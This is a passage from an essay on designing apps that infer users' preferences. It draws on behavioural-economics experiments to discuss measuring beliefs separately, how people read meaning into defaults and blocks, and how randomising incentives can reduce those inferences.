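A second method is to measure beliefs separately. The woman may take fewer shifts because she inferred from the points that the food bank had plenty of volunteers and only needed to fill awkward hours. The app could ask what she thinks, tell her how many people the food bank had turned away for lack of staff, and see whether she comes back. Economists have tried both asking and informing people in the laboratory, with the difficulties described earlier. Kanwal and Tran's model, which is so far only theoretical, has separate variables for beliefs and preferences, and includes a rule that a system must not make people's factual errors worse. That rule would forbid soothing Alice with false claims about burgers, but not with true, selective ones.

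Finally, designers should expect people to read meaning into what a system does. Suppose a health app blocks late-night food orders after a single lapse. The user may take this as a sign of distrust, as agents did in Falk and Kosfeld's game when their principals imposed a minimum, and order more during the day. An app that ignores this will infer that she has stopped caring about her health. Someone who sees an option ticked by default may also assume that most people choose it or that an expert recommends it.

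If a system set some incentives or defaults at random and told the user so, the user would have less to infer from them, though Houser's trust games suggest that this would solve only part of the problem. Kanwal and Tran's model separates what a system does from how it presents it, so a designer could in principle estimate the effect of each, but would have to vary the presentation while keeping the action the same. Heyman and Ariely varied presentation in this way when they offered students the same sweets with and without mentioning the price.
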